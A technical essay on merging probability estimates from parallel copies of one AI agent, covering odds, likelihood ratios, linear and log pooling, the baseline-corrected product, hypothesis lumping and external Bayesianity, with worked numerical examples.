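# Merging beliefs across many parallel copies of one AI agent

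## What the copies start with and what a merge should produce

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps by searching, reading, running code and drawing conclusions. An operator can run several copies at once. Each copy starts with the same beliefs, gathers evidence on its own, and returns a probability for the question at hand. Merging means combining those probabilities into the single probability the agent should hold, given everything its copies have found.

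Commercial systems already split work this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a research tool, built on Anthropic's Claude models, in which a lead agent plans a search and launches several sub-agents to carry it out in parallel. But more copies do not always bring more evidence. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe another Anthropic project, in which sixteen agents worked on a C compiler. When all sixteen tried to make the Linux kernel boot, they all hit the same bug, and the extra agents didn't help until each had a different set of files to test. A merge should count sixteen reports of the same bug as one finding, because counting them separately would greatly overstate the evidence.

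### Odds, likelihood ratios and independence

The arithmetic is easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds of a hypothesis H are P(H)/P(not H), so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1:4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. With odds, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is a single multiplication. The prior odds (before the evidence) times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds (after it).

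Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result, the odds are 3:4, and the probability of sickness is 3/7, about 0.43.

If the patient also tests positive on a second test of the same kind, with errors unrelated to those of the first, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 = 9, the odds become 9:4, and the probability is 0.69. This works because the two results are conditionally independent. A first positive leaves the chance of a second at 90% among sick patients and 30% among healthy ones. The results are still correlated when we don't know whether the patient is sick. The chance of a positive is 0.42 before any test and about 0.56 after one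 positive, because the patient is now more likely to be sick. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, makes the same point about two jurors who each notice signs of guilt. Their observations are correlated, but if the defendant's guilt is the only link between them, they are independent given whether the defendant is guilty.

If the clinic just reads out the first result twice, the second reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 0.43. Moving to 0.69 would be double counting, which means letting one piece of evidence affect the final belief more than once. The prior can also be double counted, and that is easier to overlook.

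### The target

What should a merge produce? Dietrich's answer is to treat the group as a single Bayesian agent. If the members' private evidence is E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, the group's belief in H should be

P(H | E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ),

the probability of H given all of it together. For copies of one agent this has a very concrete reading. It is what a single copy would believe if it had seen everything that all the copies saw, each item once. Call it the pooled-evidence posterior.

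Under this target, a group's merged belief can be higher or lower than every member's belief, depending on where they started. This surprises people used to averaging. Dietrich asks what a group should believe when every member gives H a probability of 70%. If they all began at 50% and each found separate evidence that raised their confidence, the group should end above 70%, since one member's evidence was already enough to get there. If they all began at 90%, each has found evidence against H, and the group should end below 70%. On Dietrich's figures, two people who both say 75% have a combined belief of 90% if their shared prior was 50%, and 50% if it was 90%. For copies, the starting point is the baseline, meaning whatever they all believed when they last agreed. This is either the original prior or the result of the previous merge.

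Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish epistemic grounds for a combined opinion, such as reflecting the evidence, from procedural ones, such as representing each member fairly. A panel of experts reporting to a government may care about both. An operator who has split one agent into several copies to investigate more mostly wants the combined opinion to reflect the evidence.

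### Why copies are easier to merge than experts

Experts usually start with different prior beliefs. When two economists disagree about a recession, they may differ partly because of what each has read and partly because of lifelong differences in outlook, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Dietrich discusses a view associated with the economist John Harsanyi that rational people differ only because they have had different information, where "information" includes every experience, even those before birth. Dietrich doesn't accept this view, and notes that even if it were true, people could not remember the prior they once shared.

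Copies have a common prior because of how the operator made them, and the operator can learn it by asking the agent for its probability just before copying it. There is also a theoretical argument that they should share a prior. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, shows that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Two copies have about as little reason to disagree about their origins as any two agents could.

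With a common prior, differences in belief come only from differences in information. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe scientists who start from one hypothesis, divide the experiments among themselves and then share the results. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who says that reconciling probabilities "makes sense if it is a question of implicitly exchanging information", but not if the differences are innate. Copies also tend to agree on how to interpret a given piece of evidence. A juror who never saw the defendant's nervous smile may have no view on how likely a guilty person is to smile like that, so Dietrich has to assume that the group accepts the interpretation of whoever saw it. Another copy of the same agent would have interpreted the smile in much the same way.

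All this holds only while the copies start out alike. If the operator tells one copy to play the sceptic and another the enthusiast, their probabilities may differ before either has opened a document.

The other complication is that real agents have limited computation and make mistakes. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers agents with a common prior who would like to be perfect Bayesians but can't do the computation. If such agents meet some easily checked consistency conditions and still knowingly disagree, their disagreement comes from a disagreement about their average error, and not fundamentally from what each knows about the world.

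Language models show both sources of difference. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran one forecasting agent five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025 (it did not). All five runs began at 0.5 and soon diverged as their searches turned up different material. Their forecasts had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. One run stayed at 0.65 for several steps and then submitted 0.28, cutting its odds by a factor of nearly five without any new evidence. The model had combined two pieces of evidence it already had, both suggesting that the site used old static maps. An ideal reasoner would have drawn the inference as soon as the material arrived.

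*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled test of how much disagreement between copies comes from evidence. Each panel had three agents with the same model and prompt but different documents. Half the documents went to all three agents and the rest went to one agent each. The researchers then set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. The agents kept 72% of their usual first-round disagreement, so different documents are enough to produce most of it. But Li and colleagues also report that panels reading identical documents at the normal temperature began with a comparable amount of disagreement. Random variation can evidently produce about as much disagreement as different evidence can, so the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its cause.

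Copies can differ because they read the same evidence differently or because they found different evidence, and the two cases call for opposite treatment. If three copies read the same file and came away with slightly different numbers, averaging is sensible because the errors partly cancel. If they read three different files, the merge should combine the evidence, and averaging would lose most of it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, describes a way to separate the two effects. The researchers froze the search results and pages an agent had collected, removed its reasoning and predictions, and gave each frozen set to models without search tools, collecting four reports per set. They could then change either the evidence or the reader while keeping the other fixed, which separates the effect of what an agent found from the effect of how it read. An operator could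 do the same with copies by having several of them read one copy's file and seeing how much their answers vary.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the way language models update internally is not, in general, Bayesian. They would leave the models as they are and keep the explicit probabilities in the software that coordinates them. On that view, the likelihood ratio calculated from a copy's report (its final odds divided by the baseline odds) measures how far the copy's belief moved, but not whether the evidence justified the move.

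### Three copies and two possible histories

Suppose an agent that reasons perfectly wants to know whether a new bridge will open late. Its prior is 0.2, or odds of 1:4. Three copies of the agent, A, B and C, investigate and report probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.333, or odds of 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each copy's odds by the prior odds of 0.25 gives the likelihood ratio of all the evidence that copy saw, which is 4 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C.

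Here are two histories that would lead to exactly these reports. All the separate items are conditionally independent, given whether the bridge opens late.

| Copy | Report | Likelihood ratio | Separate history | Overlapping history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | An engineer's memo (4) | An engineer's memo (4) |
| B | 0.6 | 6 | A contractor's lawsuit (6) | The same memo (4) and a budget notice (1.5) |
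| C | 0.333 | 2 | A site photograph (2) | A site photograph (2) |
| Pooled-evidence posterior | | | 0.923 | 0.75 |

In the separate history, each copy found something the others did not. A single agent with all three findings would multiply the prior odds by each ratio, which gives 0.25 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 12. Odds of 12 are a probability of 12/13, or 0.923.

In the overlapping history, A and B read the same memo. B's ratio of 6 is the product of the memo's 4 and the budget notice's 1.5. A single agent would count the memo once, giving odds of 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 3, or a probability of 0.75. Using 0.923 here would count the memo twice.

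The prior and the three reports are the same in both columns. We can't determine from those four numbers which history took place, so no formula that uses only them can be right in both.

The supra-Bayesian approach, which Baccelli and Stewart take as the gold standard for learning from other people's opinions, treats the reports as evidence and updates on them. Someone who has seen the reports and thinks the two histories equally likely should believe H with probability (0.923 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.84. That is a reasonable best guess for someone who lacks the record of what each copy read, but it doesn't match what the copies' evidence supports in either history. It also requires a probability for each history, which the reports don't provide. Dietrich and List similarly object to the approach in general because it is unclear where such a rich model would come from or how a group would agree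 on it.

### Three standard rules

Most practical merging uses something simpler. Three rules come up again and again, and Dietrich and List define a general form of each.

The **linear pool** is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, with weights that sum to one. With equal weights, the three reports give (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.333)/3 = 0.478.

The **log pool**, also called geometric pooling, takes the weighted geometric average instead and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal weights, the geometric average for H is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.333, or 0.464. For not-H it is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.667, or 0.511. Rescaling gives 0.464/(0.464 + 0.511) = 0.476. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. The log pool is close to the linear pool when reports are moderate,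 as they are here, but differs more when one is extreme. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), two forecasters give an outcome probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5. The log pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool would be about 0.25.

The **product rule**, or multiplicative pooling, multiplies the probabilities without taking a root, then rescales. The product is 0.1 for H and 0.133 for not-H, so the result is 0.1/0.233 = 0.429. Dietrich and List's general version also allows a fixed factor for each possibility, which the plain product rule omits.

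Both averages are commonly used. Murphy combined the five runs of the forecasting agent both ways, and averaging log odds did slightly better. Li and colleagues took the plain mean of their agents' final forecasts before adjusting it. In the bridge example, all three rules give an answer below one half, although the evidence supports 0.923 or 0.75. Better weights could not raise either average to those values, because an average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one cannot exceed the highest single report, which is 0.6.

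## Merging copies whose evidence is separate

If the operator knows that the copies found different things, the bridge example is no longer ambiguous. The operator can calculate 0.923 from the baseline and the three reports, without looking at the memo, the lawsuit or the photograph.

### The baseline-corrected product

Call the baseline b(H) and copy i's report pᵢ(H), and let Eᵢ be the evidence that copy i saw. By Bayes' rule, the pooled-evidence posterior is proportional to

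b(H) × P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ | H).

Dietrich assumes that the evidence is independent given each hypothesis, so the long term splits into P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H) × … × P(Eₙ | H). The operator doesn't know any of these likelihoods but can recover each one from a report, because Bayes' rule for copy i alone gives

P(Eᵢ | H) = pᵢ(H) × P(Eᵢ) / b(H).

P(Eᵢ) is the same for every hypothesis, so rescaling removes it. Each of the n likelihoods brings in a factor of 1/b(H), and one of these cancels the b(H) at the front. That leaves

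merged(H) ∝ p₁(H) × p₂(H) × … × pₙ(H) / b(H)ⁿ⁻¹,

where ∝ means that the two sides are equal once the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. This is the baseline-corrected product. The evidence itself has dropped out of the formula, so a copy that has read four hundred pages only needs to send back its probabilities.

For the bridge, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.333 / 0.2² = 2.5 for a late opening and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.667 / 0.8² = 0.208 against it. Rescaling so that the two add up to 1 gives a late opening a probability of 2.5/2.708 = 0.923. The same calculation is shorter in odds: 1 × 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.25² = 12, or 12 to 1 for a late opening.

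*Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich 2004), an early version of the same work, explains the exponent. Each of the n reports includes the prior information, so the formula removes it n − 1 times to count it once. Dietrich and List get the same exponent from the case where no copy finds anything. Every copy then reports the baseline, and the merge should return the baseline. A rule that multiplies the reports together and then applies a fixed correction does this only if the correction is 1/b(H)ⁿ⁻¹.

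### What the product rule and the log pool count

The plain product rule leaves out the division. Each report already includes the baseline odds of 1:4, so multiplying three reports gives (1/4)³ × 4 × 6 × 2 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.429. This counts each copy's evidence once but the baseline three times. A single agent with all three findings would have reached 0.429 only if it had started from a prior of 1/65, about 0.015. If the three copies had found nothing and still assigned a probability of 0.2, the rule would merge their reports to 0.015.

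The log pool makes a different mistake. With three copies and equal weights, it takes the cube root of each copy's odds and multiplies the results. The three cube roots of the baseline odds multiply to 1/4, so the baseline correctly counts once. But the pool also takes the cube root of the combined likelihood ratio, which reduces 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 to 3.63. The pooled odds are 0.25 × 3.63 = 0.91, which gives the probability of 0.476 calculated earlier. In effect, the log pool replaces three findings with one finding of average strength. If a hundred copies each found a separate item with a likelihood ratio of 4, the log pool would give a probability of 0.5, the same as a single copy would. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who share all their information, and multiplying for people whose information is private.

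The corrected product can look extreme. Suppose the baseline is 1% and two copies each arrive at 10%. The merged odds are (1/9)² × 99 = 1.22, so the merged probability is 55%. Each copy found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, and two such findings multiply to 121. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, report that people fail to recognise that two weak positive signals of a rare event are together strong evidence for it.

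For fixed reports, as in Dietrich's 75% example, a higher baseline means a lower merged belief, so the operator needs to get the baseline right. If the bridge's baseline was 0.2 but someone wrote down 0.3, the formula returns 0.80 instead of 0.923. The error compounds with more copies because the formula applies it n − 1 times. With ten copies, overstating the baseline odds by 10% makes the merged odds too low by a factor of about 2.4. Dietrich's model also excludes probabilities of exactly zero. A single copy that reported zero would make the merged probability zero, whatever the others had found.

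When the copies did not start alike, Dietrich's more general theorem applies. It divides each report by that copy's own prior bᵢ(H) and then multiplies by whatever prior the group adopts:

merged(H) ∝ b(H) × [p₁(H)/b₁(H)] × … × [pₙ(H)/bₙ(H)].

Suppose an operator told copy A to be a sceptic, so it started at 0.1 instead of 0.2. After reading the engineer's memo, it would report 0.308. Its odds would have risen from 1:9 to 4:9, so the likelihood ratio would still be 4 and the merge would not change. For a human group, the hard part is agreeing on b(H), and Dietrich defends a geometric average of the members' priors. An operator can use what the agent believed before anyone gave it a role. This assumes that the role changed only the starting point. A sceptic who also discounts the memo will report a smaller likelihood ratio, and the formula cannot correct for that.

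### Upco

Philosophers arrived at the product rule from another direction. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, ask what you should do when you hear someone else's probability but not their reasons. In place of the demanding supra-Bayesian approach, they propose a shortcut called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If your probability is p and your peer's is q, your new probability is

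pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This is the product rule. It agrees with full Bayesian updating if you think the chance of your peer reporting q is proportional to q when the hypothesis is true and to 1 − q when it is false. The report then has a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q), so a report of 0.5 doesn't change your credence.

That break-even point reflects upco's implicit baseline, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. Upco equals the baseline-corrected product in this case because dividing by a constant makes no difference after rescaling. Easwaran and colleagues give an example where the baseline isn't uniform. Three friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach, and all of them know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If each says 0.8, plain upco gives 0.985, though nobody has looked at a forecast. Dividing the product 0.8³ by 0.8² brings the answer back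 to 0.8. They recommend this correction whenever peers agree on a probability, collect evidence independently and then compare results, much as copies do. They credit Dietrich for the treatment and note that the formula is very similar to one Bordley published in 1982.

Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate multiplication with a coin example in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*. Two people want to know the coin's bias, and each starts out thinking every bias equally likely. Each flips it 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. Averaging their two distributions gives a curve with two humps, as though the coin were probably biased one way or the other. Multiplying them gives a single hump centred on a fair coin, which is exactly the distribution someone would hold after seeing 20 heads in 40 flips.

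Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that multiplying without knowing the other person's prior gives the same result as multiplying the two priors together first and then updating on all the evidence. They think this can be reasonable between people, because the other person's prior may reflect some expertise that you lack. That reason doesn't apply to copies, because another copy's prior is the same as your own, and multiplying by it again only counts it twice.

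### Estimating a quantity

Sometimes the question is how late the bridge will open, and each copy reports a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean mᵢ. The convenient measure of certainty here is precision, which is one divided by the variance. Multiplying normal densities adds their precisions and dividing subtracts them. If the baseline has mean m₀ and precision τ₀, the corrected product is another normal distribution, with

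precision τ = τ₁ + … + τₙ − (n − 1)τ₀

mean m = (τ₁m₁ + … + τₙmₙ − (n − 1)τ₀m₀) / τ.

Suppose the baseline is a delay of 10 days with a standard deviation of 10, so its precision is 0.01. Three copies report mean delays of 16, 14 and 12 days, with precisions of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. The merged precision is 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05. The merged mean is 15.6 days, and the standard deviation is 4.5.

The plain product would give a mean of 14 days, which is too close to the baseline, and a standard deviation of 3.8 days, which is too confident. The log pool gives the same mean because it reduces the weight of the evidence and the surplus baselines by the same factor. Its standard deviation is 6.5 days, so it is less certain than the second copy alone (5.8 days), even though it also uses evidence from two other copies.

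The subtraction can also produce a negative precision, which no distribution can have. In this simple model, evidence never makes a copy less certain, so every τᵢ is at least τ₀ and the merged precision is positive. But real copies sometimes return a wider range than they started with, perhaps because they found out how complicated the project is. Three copies that each returned a precision of 0.006 would merge to 0.018 − 0.02 = −0.002. A negative result means the model doesn't fit, and rounding it up to a small positive number would only hide the problem.

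### Splitting the baseline in advance

Statisticians face the same problem when a data set is too big for one computer. They divide the data among many machines, and each machine computes a posterior from its own share. They then have to combine the posteriors.

One way is to remove the surplus priors afterwards, as the Bayesian committee machine does when it combines models trained on separate blocks of data. The Markov combination, which Dawid and Lauritzen defined in 1993 for joining statistical models that share a parameter, also does this. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the product of the M models divided by the shared prior to the power M − 1, assuming the models are independent given the shared parameter. The paper uses an extension of it to split a large model of British lapwings into two parts, one for census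 counts and one for records of individually marked birds, linked by the birds' survival rate.

Consensus Monte Carlo, a method from Scott and colleagues, removes the surplus copies of the prior before the machines start. Each machine begins with the prior raised to the power 1/n, so the n machines together contain exactly one prior, and multiplying their posteriors gives the correct result. This is useful because each machine usually holds its posterior as a large collection of random draws, and it's awkward to divide by a density known only through draws.

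Splitting the baseline odds of 1/4 among the three bridge copies gives each copy odds of 0.63 (the cube root of 1/4), or a probability of 0.386. After reading their separate findings, the copies would report probabilities of 0.716, 0.791 and 0.558. Their odds multiply to 2.52 × 3.78 × 1.26 = 12, which is again a probability of 0.923.

For AI agents, dividing afterwards looks better. A copy with a split baseline doesn't hold a belief that anyone should act on. Its 0.386 is only a share of the group's prior, but the copy may use it to decide which lead to follow or when to stop searching. Splitting also requires the operator to know n in advance. If copy C crashes, the other two multiply to odds of 9.5 when their evidence supports 6, because C's third of the prior is missing. If every copy starts from the full baseline, the operator can merge whichever reports arrive.

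### When lumping hypotheses breaks the merge

Everything so far assumes that the copies' evidence is independent given each hypothesis. This assumption clearly fails when two copies read the same file, but it can also fail when they share nothing, because independence depends on how finely the hypotheses divide up the possibilities.

Suppose a website has gone down, and the cause is equally likely to be a failed disk, a bad update or a power cut. One copy checks the update log and finds nothing wrong. This result is certain if the update was not the cause and has a 1% chance if it was. Another copy checks the power log and also finds nothing wrong, with the same probabilities for a power cut. The two results are independent given the cause, so the copies' likelihoods can be multiplied. This gives disk : update : power = 1 : 0.01 : 0.01, so the probability that the disk failed is 0.980.

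Now suppose the operator asked only, "Was it the disk?" Each copy has ruled out one of the two alternatives and reports 1/2.01, or 0.498, up from a baseline of 1/3. The corrected product of these reports gives odds of 0.99 × 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.96, or a probability of 0.662. With the same evidence and the same rule, the answer fell from 0.980 to 0.662.

The two logs are no longer independent once we know only that the disk is fine. In that case, a clean update log has a probability of 0.505, the average of 0.01 and 1, and so does a clean power log. If the logs were independent, both would be clean about 26% of the time. Both are clean only 1% of the time, because either the update or a power cut must have caused the fault. The same dependence appears when a single agent reads both logs. At the start, a clean power log favours the disk over everything else by a factor of only 1.98, because the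 update could still be the cause. Once the agent has cleared the update, a power cut is almost the only other explanation left, and the same clean log favours the disk by a factor of about 50. The second copy reported 1.98 because it didn't know that the first copy had cleared the update.

The likelihoods in this example come from a reply to *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that nobody can objectively summarise an update over three outcomes A, B and C as an update over A and not-A. The likelihood of the evidence under not-A is an average of its likelihoods under B and C, weighted by the reader's own probabilities for B and C. Another reply illustrates this with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. A flip that lands heads is evidence against "fair" if the alternative you had in mind was a two-headed coin, and evidence for it if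 the alternative was a two-tailed coin.

One commenter in the discussion didn't think this was a paradox, arguing that updating is not well defined once the outcomes are lumped, so the trouble comes from a common mistake and not from Bayes' rule. That seems right, and copies can avoid half of the mistake. Because they share a baseline, they start with the same weights for B and C, and each copy's lumped report is correct on its own. But the first finding changes those weights, and the second copy's report can't reflect the change.

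Other merging rules have the same problem. This table shows the merged probability of a failed disk when the copies report on all three causes and when they report only on the disk.

| Rule | Merge three causes, then lump | Lump, then merge |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline-corrected product | 0.980 | 0.662 |
| Product rule (upco) | 0.980 | 0.495 |
| Log pool | 0.833 | 0.498 |
| Linear pool | 0.498 | 0.498 |

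Upco does worse than the corrected product after lumping because of an additional problem with its break-even point, which moves from 1/3 to 1/2 when the number of hypotheses drops from three to two. Easwaran and colleagues discuss this dependence and suggest choosing a more suitable default distribution. That corrects the break-even point and brings upco to 0.662, but it doesn't restore the lost independence.

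The linear pool gives the same results however the list of events changes. Dietrich and List cite a 1981 proof by McConway which implies that a rule has this property only if its answer for each event depends solely on the probabilities assigned to that event, as a linear pool's does. But when the copies' evidence is separate, the linear pool's answer is wrong whichever list is used.

The post reproduces a purer example for the log pool that Alex Mennen had already devised. Three experts give A, B and C relative odds of 2:1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:1:2. By symmetry, the log pool gives A exactly 1/3. If the experts report only on A against not-A, the pool gives 32.5%. Mennen counted this against log pooling, while the post attributes it to lumping B and C together. In the replies, Mennen tested whether a hidden uniform prior could explain the gap and concluded that it couldn't. The gap arises because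 the experts disagree about B and C given not-A, which affects the three-way calculation but not the two-way one. With a uniform baseline, the corrected product has a larger gap on the same figures, 33.3% against 30.8%.

Lumping made the merge too cautious in the website example, but it can also make the merge overconfident. Suppose two copies are investigating a coin, with every bias equally likely at the start, and each sees 3 heads in 10 flips. Each now gives the next flip a 1/3 chance of heads, down from 1/2. The corrected product is 0.2, but an agent that had seen all 20 flips would give 7/22, or 0.318. This happens because "the next flip is heads" lumps together every possible bias, and the flips are independent only once the bias is fixed. Easwaran and colleagues warn about using upco when people are estimating chances, as here. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and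 colleagues (2025) add that two people may both say 0.3, one after 30 heads in 100 flips and the other after 3 in 10, yet should respond very differently to the next few flips. They would therefore combine the evidence and derive the probability from that. They note that upco agrees with their method when the signals are independent and the prior is uniform.

One commenter points out that lumping B and C is harmless if every copy's evidence is equally likely under both. It is also harmless if only one copy has evidence that distinguishes B from C, because the other copies' likelihoods are the same for both and the product still factorises. Lumping fails in the website example because both copies had such evidence, and the two copies' evidence pointed in opposite directions.

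The remedy is to merge the copies' probabilities before lumping outcomes together. The post describes a system for interpreting Bayesian networks that gave very poor results when each piece of evidence was summarised as a factor for or against A. Keeping all the outcomes separate until the end improved the results. Copies should therefore agree on the full list of hypotheses before they separate, and each should report a probability for every hypothesis. When the question depends on an unknown rate, they should report a distribution over the rate.

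The post doesn't find a general answer to how long the list should be. Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples suggest making its entries specific enough that a model would treat the observations as separate draws. For example, two teams measuring temperatures in different years have independent data given a full set of climate parameters, but not given only "the planet is warming". An agent investigating a bridge has no such model, so the operator has to judge which explanations the copies' findings might distinguish before knowing what they will find.

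## Keeping the merged belief consistent when new evidence arrives

In the case where each copy found something different, the operator has merged the three reports on the bridge, and the agent now gives a late opening a probability of 0.923. The copies are still running when a steelworks announces a delay to a shipment of girders, and all three read the announcement. The announcement is three times as likely if the bridge will open late as if it will open on time, and it is independent of the memo, the lawsuit and the photograph once we know which is true. A single agent with all four findings would multiply the merged odds of 12 by 3 to get 36, which is a probability of 0.973.

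The final belief should be the same whether the operator merges the beliefs an hour before the announcement or an hour after it, because the evidence is the same either way.

### Merging before or after the announcement

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the copies' beliefs and then updating on evidence that every copy receives gives the same result as updating each copy and then pooling. Madansky introduced the property in 1964. In RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, it is an axiom of group rationality, on the grounds that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

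The announcement multiplies each copy's odds by 3, so reported probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.333 become 0.75, 0.818 and 0.6.

| Rule | Merge, then update | Update, then merge |
|---|---|---|
| Log pool | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Linear pool | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Product rule | 0.692 | 0.953 |
| Baseline-corrected product, original baseline | 0.973 | 0.997 |

Only the log pool passes the test. The linear pool fails narrowly, and the product rule fails by a lot because each of the three reports includes the announcement after the update, so multiplying them counts it three times. The baseline-corrected product also counts it three times if the operator keeps dividing by the original 0.2. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. The log pool gives 0.732 on both schedules, but the evidence supports 0.973.

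Even a gap of one percentage point can lose an operator money. Suppose the announcement has a 90% chance of appearing if the bridge will open late and a 30% chance otherwise. An operator who bets according to the linear pool would pay 73.3 cents today for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge opens late, with a refund if no announcement appears. If the announcement does appear, the copies update, the new pool is 0.723, and the operator would sell the ticket back for 72.3 cents, losing a cent. A bookmaker can make the loss certain by also selling the operator a small bet that the announcement will appear. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, attribute this argument to Russell and colleagues, who used it against pooling methods that don't commute with updating.

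If the merged belief depends on whether information is shared before or after the merge, whoever controls the timing has some control over the group's belief. Under the product rule, publishing the announcement just before the merge instead of just after it would raise the merged belief from 0.692 to 0.953.

### Why the log pool's weights sum to one

Suppose a rule raises each copy's odds to a power wᵢ and multiplies the results. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L that reaches every copy then changes the pooled odds by a factor of

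L^w₁ × L^w₂ × … × L^wₙ = L^(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

For the group to count the evidence once, the merged odds must change by a factor of L, the likelihood ratio, so the weights must sum to one. The log pool meets this condition when three copies each have a weight of 1/3. The product rule gives each copy a weight of 1, so a likelihood ratio of 3 becomes 27.

This shows which weights work within one family of rules. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) proved that no rule outside the family works either under certain regularity conditions, so the log pool with non-negative weights that sum to one is the only externally Bayesian formula. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) restate the result in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* for probability densities that are positive everywhere. The main condition is that, before rescaling, the pooled value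 for each possible answer depends only on the values the members give to that answer.

*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described every externally Bayesian formula. A formula that may treat different answers differently can include a fixed factor for each answer. For example, a rule could take the log pool and always double the odds of a late opening. It would give the same result on both schedules, since the order of doubling and tripling doesn't matter. Requiring unanimity, meaning that identical reports merge to that same report, removes the extra factor and leaves the log pool. Koliander and colleagues note that without restrictions of this kind, the formulas have no simple structure.

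A merging rule can also satisfy external Bayesianity while ignoring every copy but one. If copy A has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, the merged belief is always A's report, which goes from 0.5 to 0.75 on either schedule. Koliander and colleagues find that this "dictatorship" satisfies ten of their twelve axioms, and they point out that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful.

### Evidence that only one copy sees

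Suppose that only copy C reads the announcement. Its report rises from 0.333 to 0.6, and the other two stay where they were. The log pool rises from 0.476 to 0.567, because a weight of 1/3 reduces the ratio of 3 to its cube root, 1.44. But a single agent with all the evidence should still end up at 0.973, because the announcement is equally strong evidence about the bridge however many copies read it.

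The baseline-corrected product handles this case correctly if it keeps the original baseline, giving merged odds of 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 0.25² = 36. Updating one member and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating the pool, a property Koliander and colleagues call individualized Bayesianity. They prove that the corrected product is the only rule with this property that also returns the baseline when every member reports the baseline.

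Shared evidence calls for weights that sum to one, while private evidence calls for weights that each equal one. With two or more copies, no set of weights does both, and Dietrich proves in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that no other rule can handle both kinds of evidence either. In the bridge example, suppose each copy privately finds a new item with a ratio of 3, and the three items are independent. The copies' reports become 0.75, 0.818 and 0.6, and the merged odds should be 27 times what they were. If all three copies instead read the same announcement, their reports change to the same values, but the merged odds should only triple. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases.

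Beyond this one conflict, Dietrich's theory classifies evidence by who receives it: all the members (public), exactly one (private), or some number in between. It also distinguishes evidence inside the group's domain, the set of events to which the group assigns probabilities, from evidence outside it. Dietrich's example is a group that has probabilities only for the weather and hears a forecast of rain on the radio. The domain includes rain but not the radio's forecast of it, so the members can't simply condition on what they heard. They need a likelihood for each kind of weather, which is the chance of hearing that forecast given that weather.

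Under mild conditions, the rules that update properly in each case are all weighted geometric rules, which raise the members' probabilities to fixed powers, multiply them and rescale. The weights differ from case to case.

| Who may receive the evidence | Event in the domain | Evidence outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| All members | At least one weight positive | Weights sum to one (log pool) |
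| One member | Every weight positive | Every weight equals one (product rule) |
| Any number of members | Every weight positive | No rule works |

The conditions are that if every member considers all possibilities equally likely, the group should too, and that small changes in the reports should not make the group's belief jump. The product rule result holds without the second condition, and the impossibility result holds without either. The first condition amounts to assuming a uniform baseline, which is why the product rule appears here without the division. There must also be at least one possibility that no member has ruled out. If every possibility has been ruled out by at least one member, no rule can handle private evidence, and the only rules that can handle public evidence follow a single member's belief.

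Events are much easier to handle because learning the same event twice has the same effect as learning it once. Learning an event sets the probability of some possibilities to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Each possibility gets a likelihood of 0 or 1, and multiplying either number by itself doesn't change it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, however, has a combined ratio of 9 if it is counted twice.

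Dietrich offers two ways to read the impossibility. Perhaps groups can't be as rational as individuals, or perhaps the domain is too narrow, since a group with probabilities for everything it might learn would only learn events. The second reading seems right in principle, but it doesn't help an operator much, because an agent would need a probability for every document that a search might return, together with every state of the bridge.

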